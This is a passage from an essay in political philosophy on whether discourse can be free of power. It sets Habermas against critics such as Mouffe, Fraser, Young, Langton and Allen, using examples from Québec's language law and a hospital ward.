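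The political theorist Andrew Knops reads Wittgenstein the opposite way from Mouffe. In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation* (2012), he restates an argument he first made in 2007. Suppose that A speaks to B and expects a certain response. If B reacts differently, A has learned something about how B's form of life differs, and can adjust until B responds as expected. Knops argues that Habermas's exchange of claims and reasons has the same structure, since a "no" is an unexpected response and a reason is a further attempt to win a "yes". If so, people can get from one form of life to another step by step, without a leap. But a manipulator also wants to predict responses, and the same procedure would teach Anna which invented story works on Ben. Knops explains better than Mouffe how strangers come to understand each other, but he doesn't show that this understanding amounts to agreement for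 reasons.

### Schmitt and the need for a "they"

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German jurist who despised liberal parliaments and joined the Nazi party in 1933. Mouffe thinks defenders of liberal democracy should answer him rather than ignore him. He argued that democracy is rule by a people, so somebody must say who belongs to the people and who does not, and every vote needs an electoral roll. Liberalism, by contrast, is based on rights that all human beings have. He concluded that the two negate each other and that liberal democracy could not survive.

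Mouffe accepts that liberty and popular rule have different histories and ultimately incompatible demands, but she does not conclude that liberal democracy must fail. She finds the tension useful. Appeals to universal rights let outsiders challenge the limits of citizenship, while those limits create a body of citizens who can exercise rights. Political forces can settle the balance between liberty and popular rule only temporarily, and one side always dominates. She faults both Rawls and Habermas for claiming to have reconciled the two, when Rawls gives priority to liberty and Habermas to democracy.

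She extends the point from electorates to all collective identities. Any "we" needs a "they", and under some conditions a mere difference turns into a relation between friend and enemy. Politics can make this less likely but never rule it out.

An argument about electoral rolls works best for binding decisions, because a discussion has no roll. Benhabib's rule lets an outsider claim a place in the discussion by showing that the decision affects her, though Mouffe could fairly answer that the people already inside will judge whether she has shown it. Being part of a "they" may also do a person no harm, as with someone who doesn't belong to a chess club. Mouffe describes antagonism as a permanent possibility, which isn't enough to show that every existing consensus wrongs somebody.

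### Adversaries and enemies

Mouffe therefore asks democracies to turn antagonism, a struggle between enemies who have no common ground and want to destroy each other, into agonism, a struggle between adversaries who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She uses "the political" for the antagonism that can break out in any human relationship, and "politics" for the practices and institutions that try to create order in spite of it. Adversaries, whom she also calls "friendly enemies", are more than competitors for office, because they want to organize their shared world in different ways. They share an allegiance to liberty and equality, but social democrats, conservatives and neoliberals interpret these so differently that she speaks of a "conflictual consensus". Adversaries can compromise, but she sees their compromises as pauses in a continuing confrontation.

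Mouffe's agonism requires parties to offer real alternatives, so that voters can identify with a side. Public life has to give collective passions an outlet, whereas deliberative democrats, as she reads them, would keep passion out for the sake of a rational result. No party may claim to speak for the whole people. Those in power have to present the limits they set as political choices that others may contest, not as requirements of reason. Like Foucault, she does not expect to abolish power. She says the task is to find forms of it that are compatible with democratic values.

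She wrote this when Tony Blair and Gerhard Schröder were promoting a politics "beyond left and right". In Mouffe's view, because the main parties had converged on the centre, right-wing populists were almost the only people attacking the existing order, and many working-class voters went to them. That is a plausible reading of the 1990s, but she doesn't make comparisons with countries where the main parties stayed far apart, or explain why a sharper clash between parties should produce adversaries instead of enemies. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) compares her theory with sociological work on conflict and finds that she underestimates the mechanisms involved. The political theorist Eva Erman had objected in 2009 that the line between agonism and antagonism is unclear.

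A harder problem is that adversaries must share an allegiance to liberty and equality, so Mouffe seems to need the kind of agreement that she says nobody can reach by reasoning. Knops pressed this objection in 2007. Fuat Gürsözlü replied on her behalf that agonism is itself a hegemony, which openly rests on values its supporters share and excludes people who reject them. Knops reports that another critic, Allyn Fives, replied that a theory with no standard outside its own context gives no way to distinguish good political systems from bad ones.

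Mouffe agrees with Rawls that a liberal democracy cannot treat anti-liberal principles as one more legitimate option. She objects to his word "unreasonable", since he defines reasonable people partly by their acceptance of liberal terms. She prefers to say that a state cannot contain two rival principles of legitimacy, and that those who exclude the anti-liberals have made a political decision that they must answer for. This is more honest than presenting the exclusion as a requirement of reason. But people usually answer for a decision by giving reasons for it, and an anti-liberal can say just as openly that he has made a political decision to exclude her.

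### Québec's language law, told two ways

In *Language, Power, and Persuasion*, the American political theorist Margaret Kohn compares the two accounts using a dispute in Québec, an example she takes from Simone Chambers, a defender of Habermas. English speakers, a minority in Québec, had for generations taken the dominance of their language for granted. When French speakers worried about assimilation, English speakers replied, in effect, that language was a private matter. The Parti Québécois then won power and in 1977 passed the Charter of the French Language, known as Bill 101, which among other things banned commercial signs in English. Some English speakers left the province, and most of the others campaigned against the ban on signs. According to Chambers, the debate led to a new consensus that both communities had an interest in linguistic autonomy, and that French needed active support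 but not an outright ban on English in public.

Chambers sees this as Habermas's theory at work. A shopkeeper who says "my sign is my own affair" makes a claim to normative rightness. His French-speaking neighbour answers that thousands of such private choices create a city where she needs English to get a decent job. He now has to respond to her point, and she has to explain why protecting French requires taking down his sign. They end with a rule that each can accept for reasons. Habermas need not treat the quiet before 1977 as agreement, because one side had never had to answer the other.

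On Mouffe's account, the quiet would be hegemony. "Private choice" seemed neutral, but it kept English dominant. French speakers formed a "we", won an election and imposed a new order, rather than winning by a better argument, and the later settlement reflects the balance of forces at that time. That settlement also excludes people. "Both communities" means French and English, which leaves out people who speak Cree or Inuktitut, as well as immigrants, most of whom the law required to send their children to French schools.

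Each account explains something that the other handles badly. Kohn points out that English speakers saw nothing to discuss until the law forced them to listen. She argues that equality and reciprocity must be "fought for rather than assumed", since dialogue cannot produce the conditions it depends on, and that this counts against a purely discursive picture of politics. But if the outcome reflected only the balance of forces, it would be hard to explain why the majority softened its own law after hearing the minority's objections. And anyone who complains that the settlement ignored Cree speakers is asking for one that takes them into account.

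### Kohn on the language of the discussion

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard went furthest in treating conversation as conflict. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), he described speaking as making moves in a game against an opponent, sometimes just for the pleasure of a new move. He saw consensus as a passing stage in discussion, not its goal.

Kohn makes the narrower claim that the medium of discussion is uneven before anyone speaks, not that all speech is a contest. Besides Bourdieu's point that people acquire authoritative speech unequally, she uses the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's idea of speech genres, the conventions that suit a business letter, a military command or a seminar. A person can know a language very well and still be helpless in a genre she hasn't learned, like an academic who debates brilliantly but stands silent at a party. Public deliberation is also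 a genre, and it favours general arguments over personal stories and a certain kind of politeness over bluntness or deference. So even if all the speakers were truthful, sincere and well-intentioned, the standard for a clear and reasonable contribution would favour some of them.

Kohn applies this to a measure Habermas once relied on, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Its highest stage is judging by universal principles, and Kohn warns that people from non-Western cultures or with less academic schooling are less likely to reach it. They could thus score as less rational on a test of impartiality. She adds that later research found serious flaws in the scale and that Habermas reconsidered his use of it.

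She objects that Habermas's ideal requires speakers to assume that they mean the same thing by the same words. Following Bakhtin, she thinks that two conflicting meanings may both be accurate, and that the conflict can reveal something about society. "Private choice" in Québec is a fair example, since it meant freedom to one side and the slow loss of a language to the other. But the two sides could discover this only by comparing what they meant, so assuming a shared meaning was useful even though the assumption was false. Unequal skill with a genre is also a matter of degree. Schools, interpreters and patient meeting chairs can reduce it, so it is the sort of shortfall that should count in Habermas's measure.

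Kohn accepts much of this. She thinks dialogue is crucial to politics, but places it between two other steps. People need to work out their own alternatives, discuss them with the authorities, and then be able to force the authorities to take them into account. Deliberation suits the middle step, but when it is treated as the whole of politics, those who already sound reasonable get to define what reasonable means. Something similar may happen whenever a chair, a civil servant or, more recently, a language model has to write down "what we all agreed".

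### Using reasons against rational consensus

Mouffe gives all her readers reasons to believe that no consensus can rest on reasons alone. Knops argues that she contradicts this claim by arguing for it, a charge Habermas brings against critics of reason generally. Knops also argues from Mouffe's own concession that some agreements are less partial than others. If so, he says, she must accept that a least partial agreement is conceivable, and that it would be a universal consensus.

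This doesn't follow. Fractions can keep getting smaller without any being the smallest, and even the least partial agreement possible might still be partial. Mouffe can consistently say that agreements get better without ever becoming neutral.

Knops makes a stronger argument when he asks how anyone recognizes hegemony, which Laclau and Mouffe define as a particular view presented as standing for everyone. To show that a view does not stand for everyone, a critic has to compare it with what it leaves out, and that comparison already requires a wider understanding that includes both. Finding the exclusion and working towards a more inclusive agreement are therefore the same activity. Knops would keep nearly all of agonism as the stage of a discussion at which differences come out, and would drop only the claim that a consensus without exclusion is impossible. Gürsözlü calls this an attempt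 to absorb a rival theory into deliberative theory.

Mouffe has a better defence against the charge of contradiction than her critics allow. In the passage she quotes, Wittgenstein says that he would certainly give the other man reasons. She can argue with readers who share her attachment to liberty and equality, because reasons work among people with that much in common, and she expects them to run out with people who share less. In a note to the longer paper, Mouffe calls agonistic pluralism a "redescription" of liberal democracy, a term she takes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty. A redescription offers people a new way to see what they are already doing, and they can judge it by what it helps them notice.

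That defence fits most of what she writes, but not her insistence that consensus without exclusion is a "conceptual impossibility". In *Agonistics*, Mouffe (2013) still holds that the search for such a consensus must be abandoned. A redescription can persuade readers to look for excluded people in every agreement, which is sensible, but it cannot prove that they will always find some. An English-speaking shopkeeper in Montréal could see that the settlement over signs left out the Cree without accepting that the next one must leave out someone else.

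## Fraser, Young and Allen: inequality inside apparently open discussion

Mouffe asks Habermas's followers to give up the search for a consensus that leaves nobody out. Most feminist critics of Habermas do not go that far. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser had complained that Foucault offered no way to tell acceptable power from unacceptable. She thinks Habermas does offer one, the ideal of free and equal discussion, but fails to apply it where women most need it. Iris Marion Young also accepts the ideal, but argues that its usual form rewards one style of speaking. Lynn Sanders thinks democrats have other work to do before they aspire to the ideal. Amy Allen would keep it, but denies that anyone learns to reason outside relations of power.

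### The family on the side of understanding

In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas bases his account of modern society on his distinction between two kinds of action. Some parts of society, such as the family and public debate, hold together because people share norms and can talk about them. He calls these the lifeworld. Other parts, which he calls systems, run on money and official power. A shopper and a supermarket need to agree only on the price, and a tax office doesn't have to persuade anybody. Habermas worries that the systems are spreading into the lifeworld, a process he calls colonization.

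Fraser examined this account in 1985 in "What's Critical About Critical Theory?", which opens her collection *Fortunes of Feminism* (2013). Habermas says almost nothing about gender in his book, so she works out what his categories imply about it.

Fraser begins with raising children. Habermas counts it as symbolic reproduction, the work of passing on language, norms and identities. He counts paid work as material reproduction, a society's dealings with its physical environment. But a parent who teaches a child to say "please" also feeds her, baths her and keeps her away from the stairs. Likewise, people who produce food and goods for pay also produce social meanings and form identities. Fraser concludes that raising children does not differ in kind from other work.

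The difference matters because Habermas thinks a society can leave material reproduction to markets and bureaucracies, but that leaving symbolic reproduction to them causes what he calls pathologies. Raising children would then have to stay separate from paid work, and many feminists see that separation as a main support of women's subordination. Fraser replies that there is no evidence that children in commercial day care turn out any more "pathological" than children whose mothers raise them full-time in the suburbs.

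She then turns to the family. Habermas treats the modern family as a standard case of people coordinating through shared norms, and the capitalist economy as the standard case of coordination through money. Fraser cites feminist research on how couples make decisions, handle money and, in some homes, use violence. Households, she writes, are places of "(usually exploitative) exchanges of services, labor, cash, and sex", as well as of coercion. Managers and their staff also rely on some shared norms, however unfairly they arrived at them. The family and the economy both mix agreement with calculation, in different proportions.

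Habermas says he intends only a difference of degree. Fraser acknowledges this, but judges him by how he uses the distinction. When he finds money and power at work in families, he treats them as having entered from the economy and the state, but on her account they were already there.

### Agreement that nobody reached

Suppose Ben has a wife, Clara, and two small children. He has always been able to sleep in on Saturdays because Clara gets up with them, and when he gives the day to Anna, Clara looks after them until evening. Nobody asks her. Ben doesn't threaten her and she doesn't object. If a friend asked, both would say this is just how they do things.

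Habermas can describe this household with his distinction between agreement that rests on custom, which people absorb before they can question it, and agreement that they reach through free and equal discussion. Fraser calls the first kind "normatively secured" and the second "communicatively achieved". Clara and Ben's agreement is of the first kind, and though it may be fair, they have never had to find out whether it is.

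Habermas distinguishes agreement people reach through discussion from agreement they take for granted, but Fraser points out that he sometimes uses "communicative action" for action based on either kind. A family can therefore count as a place of communicative action even if its members have never discussed their arrangement, and readers may wrongly assume that they have. Fraser finds the distinction useful and thinks it fits research on married couples in which husbands tended to decide what the couple talked about while wives asked the questions and kept the conversation going.

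Fraser complains that Habermas doesn't follow it through. Custom in a male-headed household is also a form of power, but in this theory he keeps the word "power" for bureaucracies. Fraser calls that "a grave mistake" and would distinguish domestic-patriarchal power from bureaucratic power. The criticism is fair to the 1981 book, but it is odder in light of the 1974 essay on distorted communication, in which Habermas had asked how the members of a family share power. If he had carried that question into the book, he could have described Clara's Saturdays without treating them as an invasion from the economy.

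The omission affects what Habermas recommends. He thinks that welfare measures and family-law reforms carry a danger that workplace reforms do not, because they bring money and official procedure into relations that depend on mutual understanding. Fraser answers that if workers' gaining rights against their employers is progress, then wives' gaining rights against their husbands is also progress in principle. She partly agrees with him, since welfare offices do take over deciding what their clients need. Because most of those clients are women, many women exchange dependence on a husband for dependence on an office that men have designed.

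Fraser still takes her remedy from Habermas. She thinks the key to change is replacing agreement by custom with agreement by discussion, in firms and government departments as well as at home. But she adds that men have long controlled the terms people use in these discussions, which she calls the "means of interpretation and communication". For example, if "work" means what Ben does at the hospital, then Clara is assumed from the start to have Saturdays free.

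### Why "leave your rank at the door" favours rank

Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, moves from the household to discussion among citizens. The public sphere, in Habermas's sense, is the space in which private persons debate common affairs and hold the state to account. Fraser considers the idea indispensable. She objects to four assumptions in the version he described in his 1962 history:

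1. People can set aside differences of status and deliberate as if they were equals, so democracy does not require social equality.
2. A single public is better than many competing ones.
3. Discussion should keep to the common good and leave out private interests and private issues.
4. Public debate needs a sharp separation between civil society and the state.

Historians had given Fraser reasons to doubt that people in the early public sphere ever set status aside. Joan Landes argued that French republicans cultivated an austere style of speech, which they praised as rational and manly, in opposition to the salons where women had influence. Geoff Eley described the clubs and societies of England, France and Germany as a training ground for middle-class men preparing to govern. Talking as though rank did not matter set these men apart from the aristocrats above them and the common people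 below. Fraser finds it ironic that people could gain status by claiming to have set it aside.

Formal exclusion ended in time, but she thinks the problem remained. Suppose the hospital calls a meeting about rotas and the chair asks everyone to ignore rank. The consultants know how such meetings go, because people like them have always run them. A junior nurse seems rude if she speaks too bluntly, and people forget that she spoke if she is too cautious. Ben might want to say that swapping shifts is easy for people whom nobody dares refuse, but the chair's rule makes it bad manners to mention rank, even though the inequality is still there.

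Fraser therefore recommends that people name the inequalities in a discussion, at least in most cases. She rightly notes that this fits the spirit of Habermas's later work. His ideal presuppositions allow anyone to assert anything, including that one speaker intimidates another. They require that rank not count as a reason, but people can still discuss it. Her objection counts against the polite conversation of the coffee houses, and against Habermas to the extent that he took that conversation as a model.

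Fraser also makes a stronger claim, that people can deliberate as peers only if society removes systematic inequality. This requires a rough equality that rules out lasting relations of dominance, but not equal incomes. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen objected that policies to help people form movements, associations and parties would do more for equal participation than redistribution, which has economic costs. Fraser supports such policies, but doubts that they can make participation equal while deep inequality continues. Her examples show that inequality affects discussions that are open to all, but not how much inequality would stop people from deliberating as peers. Her standard is also hard to meet in practice, because people would have to agree on greater equality through discussions that existing inequality makes unfair.

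### Counterpublics

Fraser's solution is that people with little power can begin outside the main arena. If there were only one public, she argues, they would have to work out their needs and aims in front of those with more power. In practice, women, workers, people of colour, and gay men and lesbians have repeatedly formed what she calls "subaltern counterpublics" (subaltern means subordinate), where they develop their own accounts of "their identities, interests, and needs".

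On the ward, a counterpublic might start as a group chat among the junior nurses. Ben mentions his eleven Saturdays, and three others say they have similar tallies. He had thought the problem was particular to his friendship with Anna, but now it looks like a problem with the ward. Once somebody gives it a name, the nurses can raise it at the next rota meeting without each having to explain it from the beginning.

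Fraser's own example is the American women's movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookshops, publishers, festivals and local meetings. Women there coined terms such as "sexism", "the double shift" and "sexual harassment". Fraser wrote in 1990 that, until quite recently, most people had thought domestic violence was a private matter between a small number of couples. Feminists worked out among themselves the view that it was widespread and systematic, then argued for that view in public until domestic violence became a common concern. Fraser therefore opposes keeping private issues out of public debate, because nobody can know before the debate whether an issue is private, and calling it private usually protects whoever benefits from silence.

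Counterpublics give people a place to withdraw and regroup, and to prepare for a wider argument. Fraser acknowledges that some are anti-democratic and that even well-meaning ones can also exclude people. In *The Public Sphere in the Field of Power*, the sociologist Craig Calhoun asks whether they may be useful accommodations to the failures of the larger public without being fully attractive alternatives to it. The nurses' chat, for example, has no vote on the rota. Fraser partly answers this by distinguishing weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics, such as parliaments, which also make decisions. She would like more strong publics, for instance in self-managed workplaces and child-care centres, but admits that she doesn't know how they should be accountable to everyone else.

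Fraser thinks that even a society without systematic inequality would need several publics, because no single arena is neutral between cultural styles. This comes close to Mouffe's view, but Fraser sees nothing in principle to prevent people from different publics from reasoning their way to an agreement. Whether they share enough to do so is, for her, an empirical question. People belong to more than one public and have more than one identity, and they can learn one another's ways of speaking with practice.

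Fraser explicitly keeps the public sphere as an ideal. In a note, she criticizes the "overly facile" argument that it is worthless as an ideal because it has served the interests of a class. Historians can criticize the coffee houses only because they have an idea of what open discussion should be.

### What Habermas conceded

Habermas came to accept much of this criticism. He and Fraser both credited a conference on his book at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 1989. In a preface written the next year for a reissue, Habermas (1990) grants Eley's objections that he had idealized the middle-class public and had been wrong to speak of a single public. He writes that the picture changes if one allows for competing publics from the start.

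In 1962 Habermas mentioned a "plebeian" public among the Jacobins of the French Revolution and the Chartists, the British workers who campaigned for the vote, but he set it aside as a suppressed variant of the middle-class public. Later research on English radicals persuaded him that working people had developed a political culture with its own organizations and practices. He also learned from Mikhail Bakhtin's book on Rabelais and popular festivity that excluding people produces counter-effects that the powerful can't neutralize.

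Habermas went further on women. Poor men had also lacked political rights, but he now thought that the exclusion of women had a structural significance that theirs did not, because the structure of the public, and its relation to the private household, depended on the division between the sexes. He took this from the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued that modern theories of the social contract had replaced the rule of fathers with the rule of men as brothers. He also conceded that equal civil rights had not by themselves removed women's disadvantages, and that his model of the public had been too rigid. Carriquiry (2019), in *De la «esfera pública plebeya» a las esferas públicas en plural*, regards the revised, plural idea of the public as Habermas's mature view.

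Habermas still maintained that Pateman's criticism appeals to the rights to inclusion and equality that are part of the liberal public's understanding of itself, rather than denying them. The common people at a royal ceremony were only an audience and had no shared language in which to object, whereas the middle-class public spoke in terms that the labour movement and the women's movement could take up and use to change it from within. Fraser agrees with him almost completely on this. But in his reply he does not discuss the burden on the people whom the public had left out, who had to do the work of changing it in a style of speech that others had set.

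### Young and Sanders on the style of good argument

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) focused on that style. In "Communication and the Other" (1996) she argued that advocates of deliberation model it on courts, parliaments and scientific debate, which for most of their history admitted few people besides educated men. Like Kohn, she thought that the norms of these places favour general arguments. She thought they also favour assertive speech over tentative or conciliatory speech, and calm delivery over visible anger or hurt. Young held that people mistake these norms for those of reason itself, when they belong to particular institutions and come more easily to some groups than to others.

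She proposed to add other ways of speaking that she thought democratic discussion needs:

- **Greeting** covers the words and gestures by which people acknowledge one another before they get to the issue, such as asking after someone's health or offering a drink. It produces no argument, but people who feel slighted seldom listen well.
- **Rhetoric** covers humour, figures of speech and attention to a particular audience. Young thought that all speech has some rhetoric in it, including the plain style of people who claim to use none.
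- **Storytelling** lets people convey what a situation is like from where they stand. Wheelchair users who ask a university for money can explain through stories what a day on the campus involves. The Lakota, a Native American people, can explain in this way why the Black Hills of South Dakota matter to them, when outsiders don't share the premises of their argument.

Seyla Benhabib, who edited the volume in which Young's essay appeared, objected in her own chapter that these forms belong to everyday conversation and cannot be the language of public institutions. She argued that a law has to rest on reasons that everyone subject to it can examine, and that a moving story is not such a reason. This is a good objection to putting stories in a statute, but Young was writing mainly about how people come to understand what a statute should deal with. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young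 wrote that greeting, rhetoric and stories supplement argument rather than replace it. She also admitted that people can use them to manipulate, as they can use arguments, and saw no remedy except further criticism.

A more serious difficulty is that telling a story well is also a skill. A relative who can make a hospital board first laugh and then fall silent has an advantage over one who mumbles. Accepting more kinds of speech helps people who are good at something other than formal argument, but it does not help the rest.

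*Inclusion and Democracy* also distinguishes two kinds of exclusion. External exclusion keeps people out of the discussion. With internal exclusion, people can speak, but their words have no chance of influencing anyone because the others find what they say quaint, emotional or irrelevant. Habermas's rule that everyone may take part addresses external exclusion. Internal exclusion can occur without breaking any of his rules, if one reads them as permissions to speak. If one reads them more generously, as requiring equal consideration, the rules prohibit both.

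Young kept the ideal of deliberation. In "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001) she staged a dispute between a deliberative democrat and an activist who would rather protest outside a meeting than join it. The activist argues that even in an inclusive meeting, the participants may share premises they learned from an unequal society, so any agreement they reach would only confirm those premises. Young thought the activist had a strong case under present conditions. She concluded that the ideal is most useful as a standard for criticizing actual meetings, and that people should be slow to think any meeting satisfies it.

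Lynn Sanders, an American political scientist, drew a harsher conclusion in "Against Deliberation" (1997). She argued that calls for rational, moderate and unselfish discussion discredit in advance people whose speech is impassioned or who speak for a particular group. Deliberation also depends on mutual respect, which nobody can create by announcing it. Drawing partly on research on American juries, she argued that some citizens sound more authoritative than others whatever they say. Observers who see an orderly discussion may also infer that its members respect one another, even when they don't.

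Sanders suggested testimony as an alternative model, in which people would tell others how things look from their own position without having to find common ground or keep calm. Testimony does not tell a group what to do when testimonies conflict and it still has to decide, as a hospital does when it sets a rota. Her argument is also less opposed to deliberation than her title, "Against Deliberation", suggests. She wants those who seldom speak in public to learn to do so and those who usually dominate to learn to listen, and a defender of equal discussion would want both. She mainly objects to treating deliberation as the cure for unequal standing, because she thinks more equal standing has to come first.

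### When "no" does not count as a refusal

The critics so far describe people whose speech carries too little weight. The philosophers Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby described a case in which a speaker says the right words but fails to perform the act those words are meant to perform.

Langton set it out in "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), using J. L. Austin's idea that people do things in speaking. She distinguishes three ways to silence someone. A speaker may say nothing, because she is afraid or thinks it useless. She may speak but not get the result she wants, as when she invites people to a party and no one comes. Or she may speak, but her words don't count as the act she intends. Langton borrows an example of the third from Donald Davidson, in which an actor sees a real fire in the theatre and shouts to warn the audience, but they hear it as part of his performance and applaud,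 so he has not warned them.

Langton argues that the same can happen to a woman who refuses sex. If a man understands her "no" as a refusal and rapes her anyway, she has refused and he has overridden her. But another man may have learned to hear a woman's "no" as part of the game. He knows what the word means but doesn't recognize that she is refusing, so on Langton's account her refusal has misfired, as the actor's warning did. Langton was defending the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography silences women, and suggested that pornography teaches men to hear them this way. The philosophical argument can't establish that causal claim, but its account of silencing would hold even if men learned this elsewhere.

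Hornsby explained in "Disempowered Speech" (1995) why a hearer can have so much influence over what a speaker does. People can warn, promise and refuse because others in their language community are ready to take their words as they mean them. She called this reciprocity. It usually takes no effort, and people don't notice it until it is missing.

The account has met serious objections. Daniel Jacobson pointed out in 1995 that if the woman has not refused, it might seem to follow that the man has not raped her. Langton and Hornsby answered in 1998 that failing to refuse is not consenting, so she has not consented, whatever he took her to be doing. Alexander Bird argued in 2002 that she does refuse, because a refusal doesn't depend on the hearer's recognizing it. If he is right, the man fails to understand a refusal she has made, which is still a grave failure of communication. In practice,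 a man's claim that he didn't recognize a refusal also calls for caution, because he has an obvious motive for making it.

Fraser had made a similar point with a different argument. In 1985 she noted that the citizen in Habermas's theory must be able to speak and give consent, while the law in most jurisdictions still did not recognize rape within marriage. She quoted Pateman's remark that women find their speech "persistently and systematically invalidated in the crucial matter of consent". In 1990 she also quoted the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who wrote of subordinate groups that are "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no.'"

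This is awkward for Habermas because his account of agreement depends on the hearer's freedom to say "no". His rules guarantee that a person may say it, but they assume that others will recognize it when she does. Ben has met a mild version of this problem, since Anna's laugh keeps his hesitation from becoming an objection that she has to answer. But Langton and Hornsby's argument also supports Habermas in part. It depends on the idea that speech normally works through mutual recognition and that a society wrongs people when it withholds this from them, which is a standard very like his.

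### Allen: power in the making of the person who reasons

All these critics can imagine a discussion that goes right. Clara and Ben might finally talk at length about Saturdays, with her work counting as work and her objections as objections. At the end, Clara might sincerely say she would rather be the one at home with the children. The American philosopher Amy Allen asks how Clara came to want this and to find it reasonable.

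Allen developed her answer in "Systematically Distorted Subjectivity?" (2007) and in her book *The Politics of Our Selves* (2008). She begins from Habermas's account of how children become people who can reason and answer for themselves. Following the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, Habermas holds that a child becomes an individual by taking over others' expectations of her. At first she does as her parents say because they can reward and punish her and she needs their love. Later she treats their rules as norms that anyone should follow, and eventually she learns to ask whether a norm is justified.

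Habermas regards the parents' authority as harmless in principle, since the child will eventually be able to question it. Allen objects that the child acquires this ability by first taking in norms that she can't yet question, from people who have power over her. If her society subordinates women, some of those norms will subordinate her. Drawing on Judith Butler's *The Psychic Life of Power* (1997), Allen adds that the child becomes attached to these norms because she first received love and recognition on their terms. An adult may see that an ideal of femininity is unfair and still feel that without it she would not be herself.

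Fraser objects to inequality between the people in a discussion, which equal conditions could in principle remove. Allen goes further and finds power in how each person became able to take part, including in their ability to consent and to judge what is a good reason. Like the later Foucault, she thinks that power gives people abilities as well as limiting them, and that autonomy, the ability to reflect on norms and change oneself, is real even though power helped to form it. She therefore does not conclude that consent is a sham or that reasoning is disguised domination. She also criticizes Butler for blurring dependency and subordination. All children depend on adults, but adults don't have to raise girls to defer to boys.

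The history of a belief does not decide whether it is true, as Foucault said of psychiatry, but this reply works less well for judgments about what one may reasonably ask of others. Someone who learned arithmetic from a tyrant can check a sum by doing it again. Clara checks whether the arrangement is fair by consulting her sense of fairness, which is what is in question. Comparing it with other people's helps, unless they all grew up with the same arrangement.

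Allen extended the argument to politics in "The Unforced Force of the Better Argument" (2012), an article on Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). Habermas argues there that law is legitimate when it draws on communicative power, which arises when people form a common conviction through free discussion and are prepared to act on it. He adapted the idea from Hannah Arendt and contrasts it with strategic uses of power. Allen objects that his account therefore requires communicative power to be free of strategic power. He admits that the two mix in practice, but treats the mixture as contamination to filter out as far as possible. She thinks they are always mixed, because people form their convictions in societies that have already shaped who they are.

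The women's movement seems to support her view. Its members came to see sexual harassment as an injustice by talking with one another, which looks like communicative power in its clearest form. They also brought lawsuits, organized protests and embarrassed employers, and without that pressure many people would never have listened to the argument. People in Fraser's counterpublics likewise both talk things through and prepare to agitate. Habermas could accept all this and reply that he only needs to distinguish communicative power from pressure when judging a law, and doesn't expect to find either alone. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can tell them apart reliably enough for him to depend so heavily on the distinction.

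Allen keeps the values of equal respect and reciprocity and uses them to criticize existing society, but she gives up Habermas's claim that anyone who argues is committed to them simply by arguing. In the last part of *The Politics of Our Selves*, and more fully in *The End of Progress* (2016), she treats them as commitments that people in modern Western societies have inherited. She thinks these people can hold them firmly while admitting that the history of these commitments includes colonial rule and that others may have reasons to see things differently. She also doubts that individuals can reason themselves out of attachments such as Clara's. She argues that they are more likely to loosen these attachments by joining others who offer a different kind of recognition, so that they can give up an old idea of themselves without losing their sense of being someone.

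## What the critics and Habermas actually disagree about

Amy Allen thinks that power helps to make every speaker, and also that people can reason with one another. Habermas thinks that people can reason with one another, and also that most actual talk falls short of his conditions. The two can't be disagreeing about the bare statement that no discourse is free of power. That statement, the saturation claim, can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides slide from one to another:

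- Influence: every utterance affects what other people do.
- Inequality: every exchange takes place under unequal conditions.
- Success: every speaker aims at getting his or her way with the hearer.

Habermas can accept the claims about influence and inequality. He has to deny only the claim about success.

### A question at the end of a meeting

The manager of Anna and Ben's ward has put the July schedule on the screen, with five minutes left in the shift. She asks, "Any objections?" Ben, one of the youngest people in the room, says "No".

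The manager's question has already changed Ben's situation. A minute ago he could keep quiet without committing himself to anything. Now his silence would pass for consent, and if he complains on Thursday she can tell him he had his chance. His "No" changes her situation too, because she can print the schedule and expect him to work it. This is what Foucault means by acting on other people's actions. He adds that exchanges of words may have results in the realm of power "as their objective or as their consequence". The influence claim is about consequences, not about what Ben or the manager was trying to do.

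Habermas has no reason to deny that talk changes how people act. He devised the concept of communicative action to explain how people coordinate, and they could not coordinate through talk that had no effect on what they did.

The conditions of the meeting are also unequal. The manager writes Ben's appraisal every September. Ben has to answer in front of eleven colleagues who want to go home. The senior nurses saw a draft last week and got their changes in. Even the word "objections" makes asking for a different day sound like a complaint. All of this is true even if the manager means well and Ben likes the schedule.

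In *Ideal Theory, Real Rationality* (2000), the Danish social scientist Bent Flyvbjerg lists five requirements that Habermas places on discourse. One is that the participants neutralize existing differences of power so that these have no effect on the consensus. The differences may exist, provided that they don't produce the answer. Suppose Ben has read the schedule, it suits him, and he would say the same to a friend in the pub. The manager still controls his appraisal, but that isn't why he said "No." Now suppose that his daughter has a hospital appointment on the fourteenth, and he says "No" because he doesn't want to be the one who makes trouble. This time the inequality explains his answer.

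Habermas treated the ideal presuppositions as a standard, but he thought nobody could meet them in full. His reason, according to Ingram (2005) in *Foucault and Habermas*, was that people can examine only part of what they take for granted at any one time.

Flyvbjerg is not satisfied with this. He sides with thinkers, including Foucault and Nietzsche, who hold that power penetrates communication at all times, and he reports their conclusion that a concept of communication without power is therefore meaningless. He fairly complains that Habermas names poverty, abuse, degradation and missing institutions as barriers to discussion but says little about the relations of power that created them. Their conclusion about communication doesn't follow, however. Flyvbjerg himself tells researchers to ask in each case whether people were seeking consensus or exercising power, which they could not do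 if the two ideas were the same.

Accepting the inequality claim creates a problem for Habermas, because he relied on the people involved to sense the difference between agreeing and giving in. Ben, for example, might not know why he said "No". It has never occurred to him that a schedule might have to make room for a child's appointment, because on this ward no schedule ever has. Neither he nor anyone else in the room knows whether he would have given the same answer to a manager with no hold over him. If conditions are unequal everywhere, the difference between agreeing and giving in is still real, but the people who have to notice it are often badly placed to do so. This is a more serious difficulty than the charge of utopianism, and the feminist critics press it harder than Foucault does.

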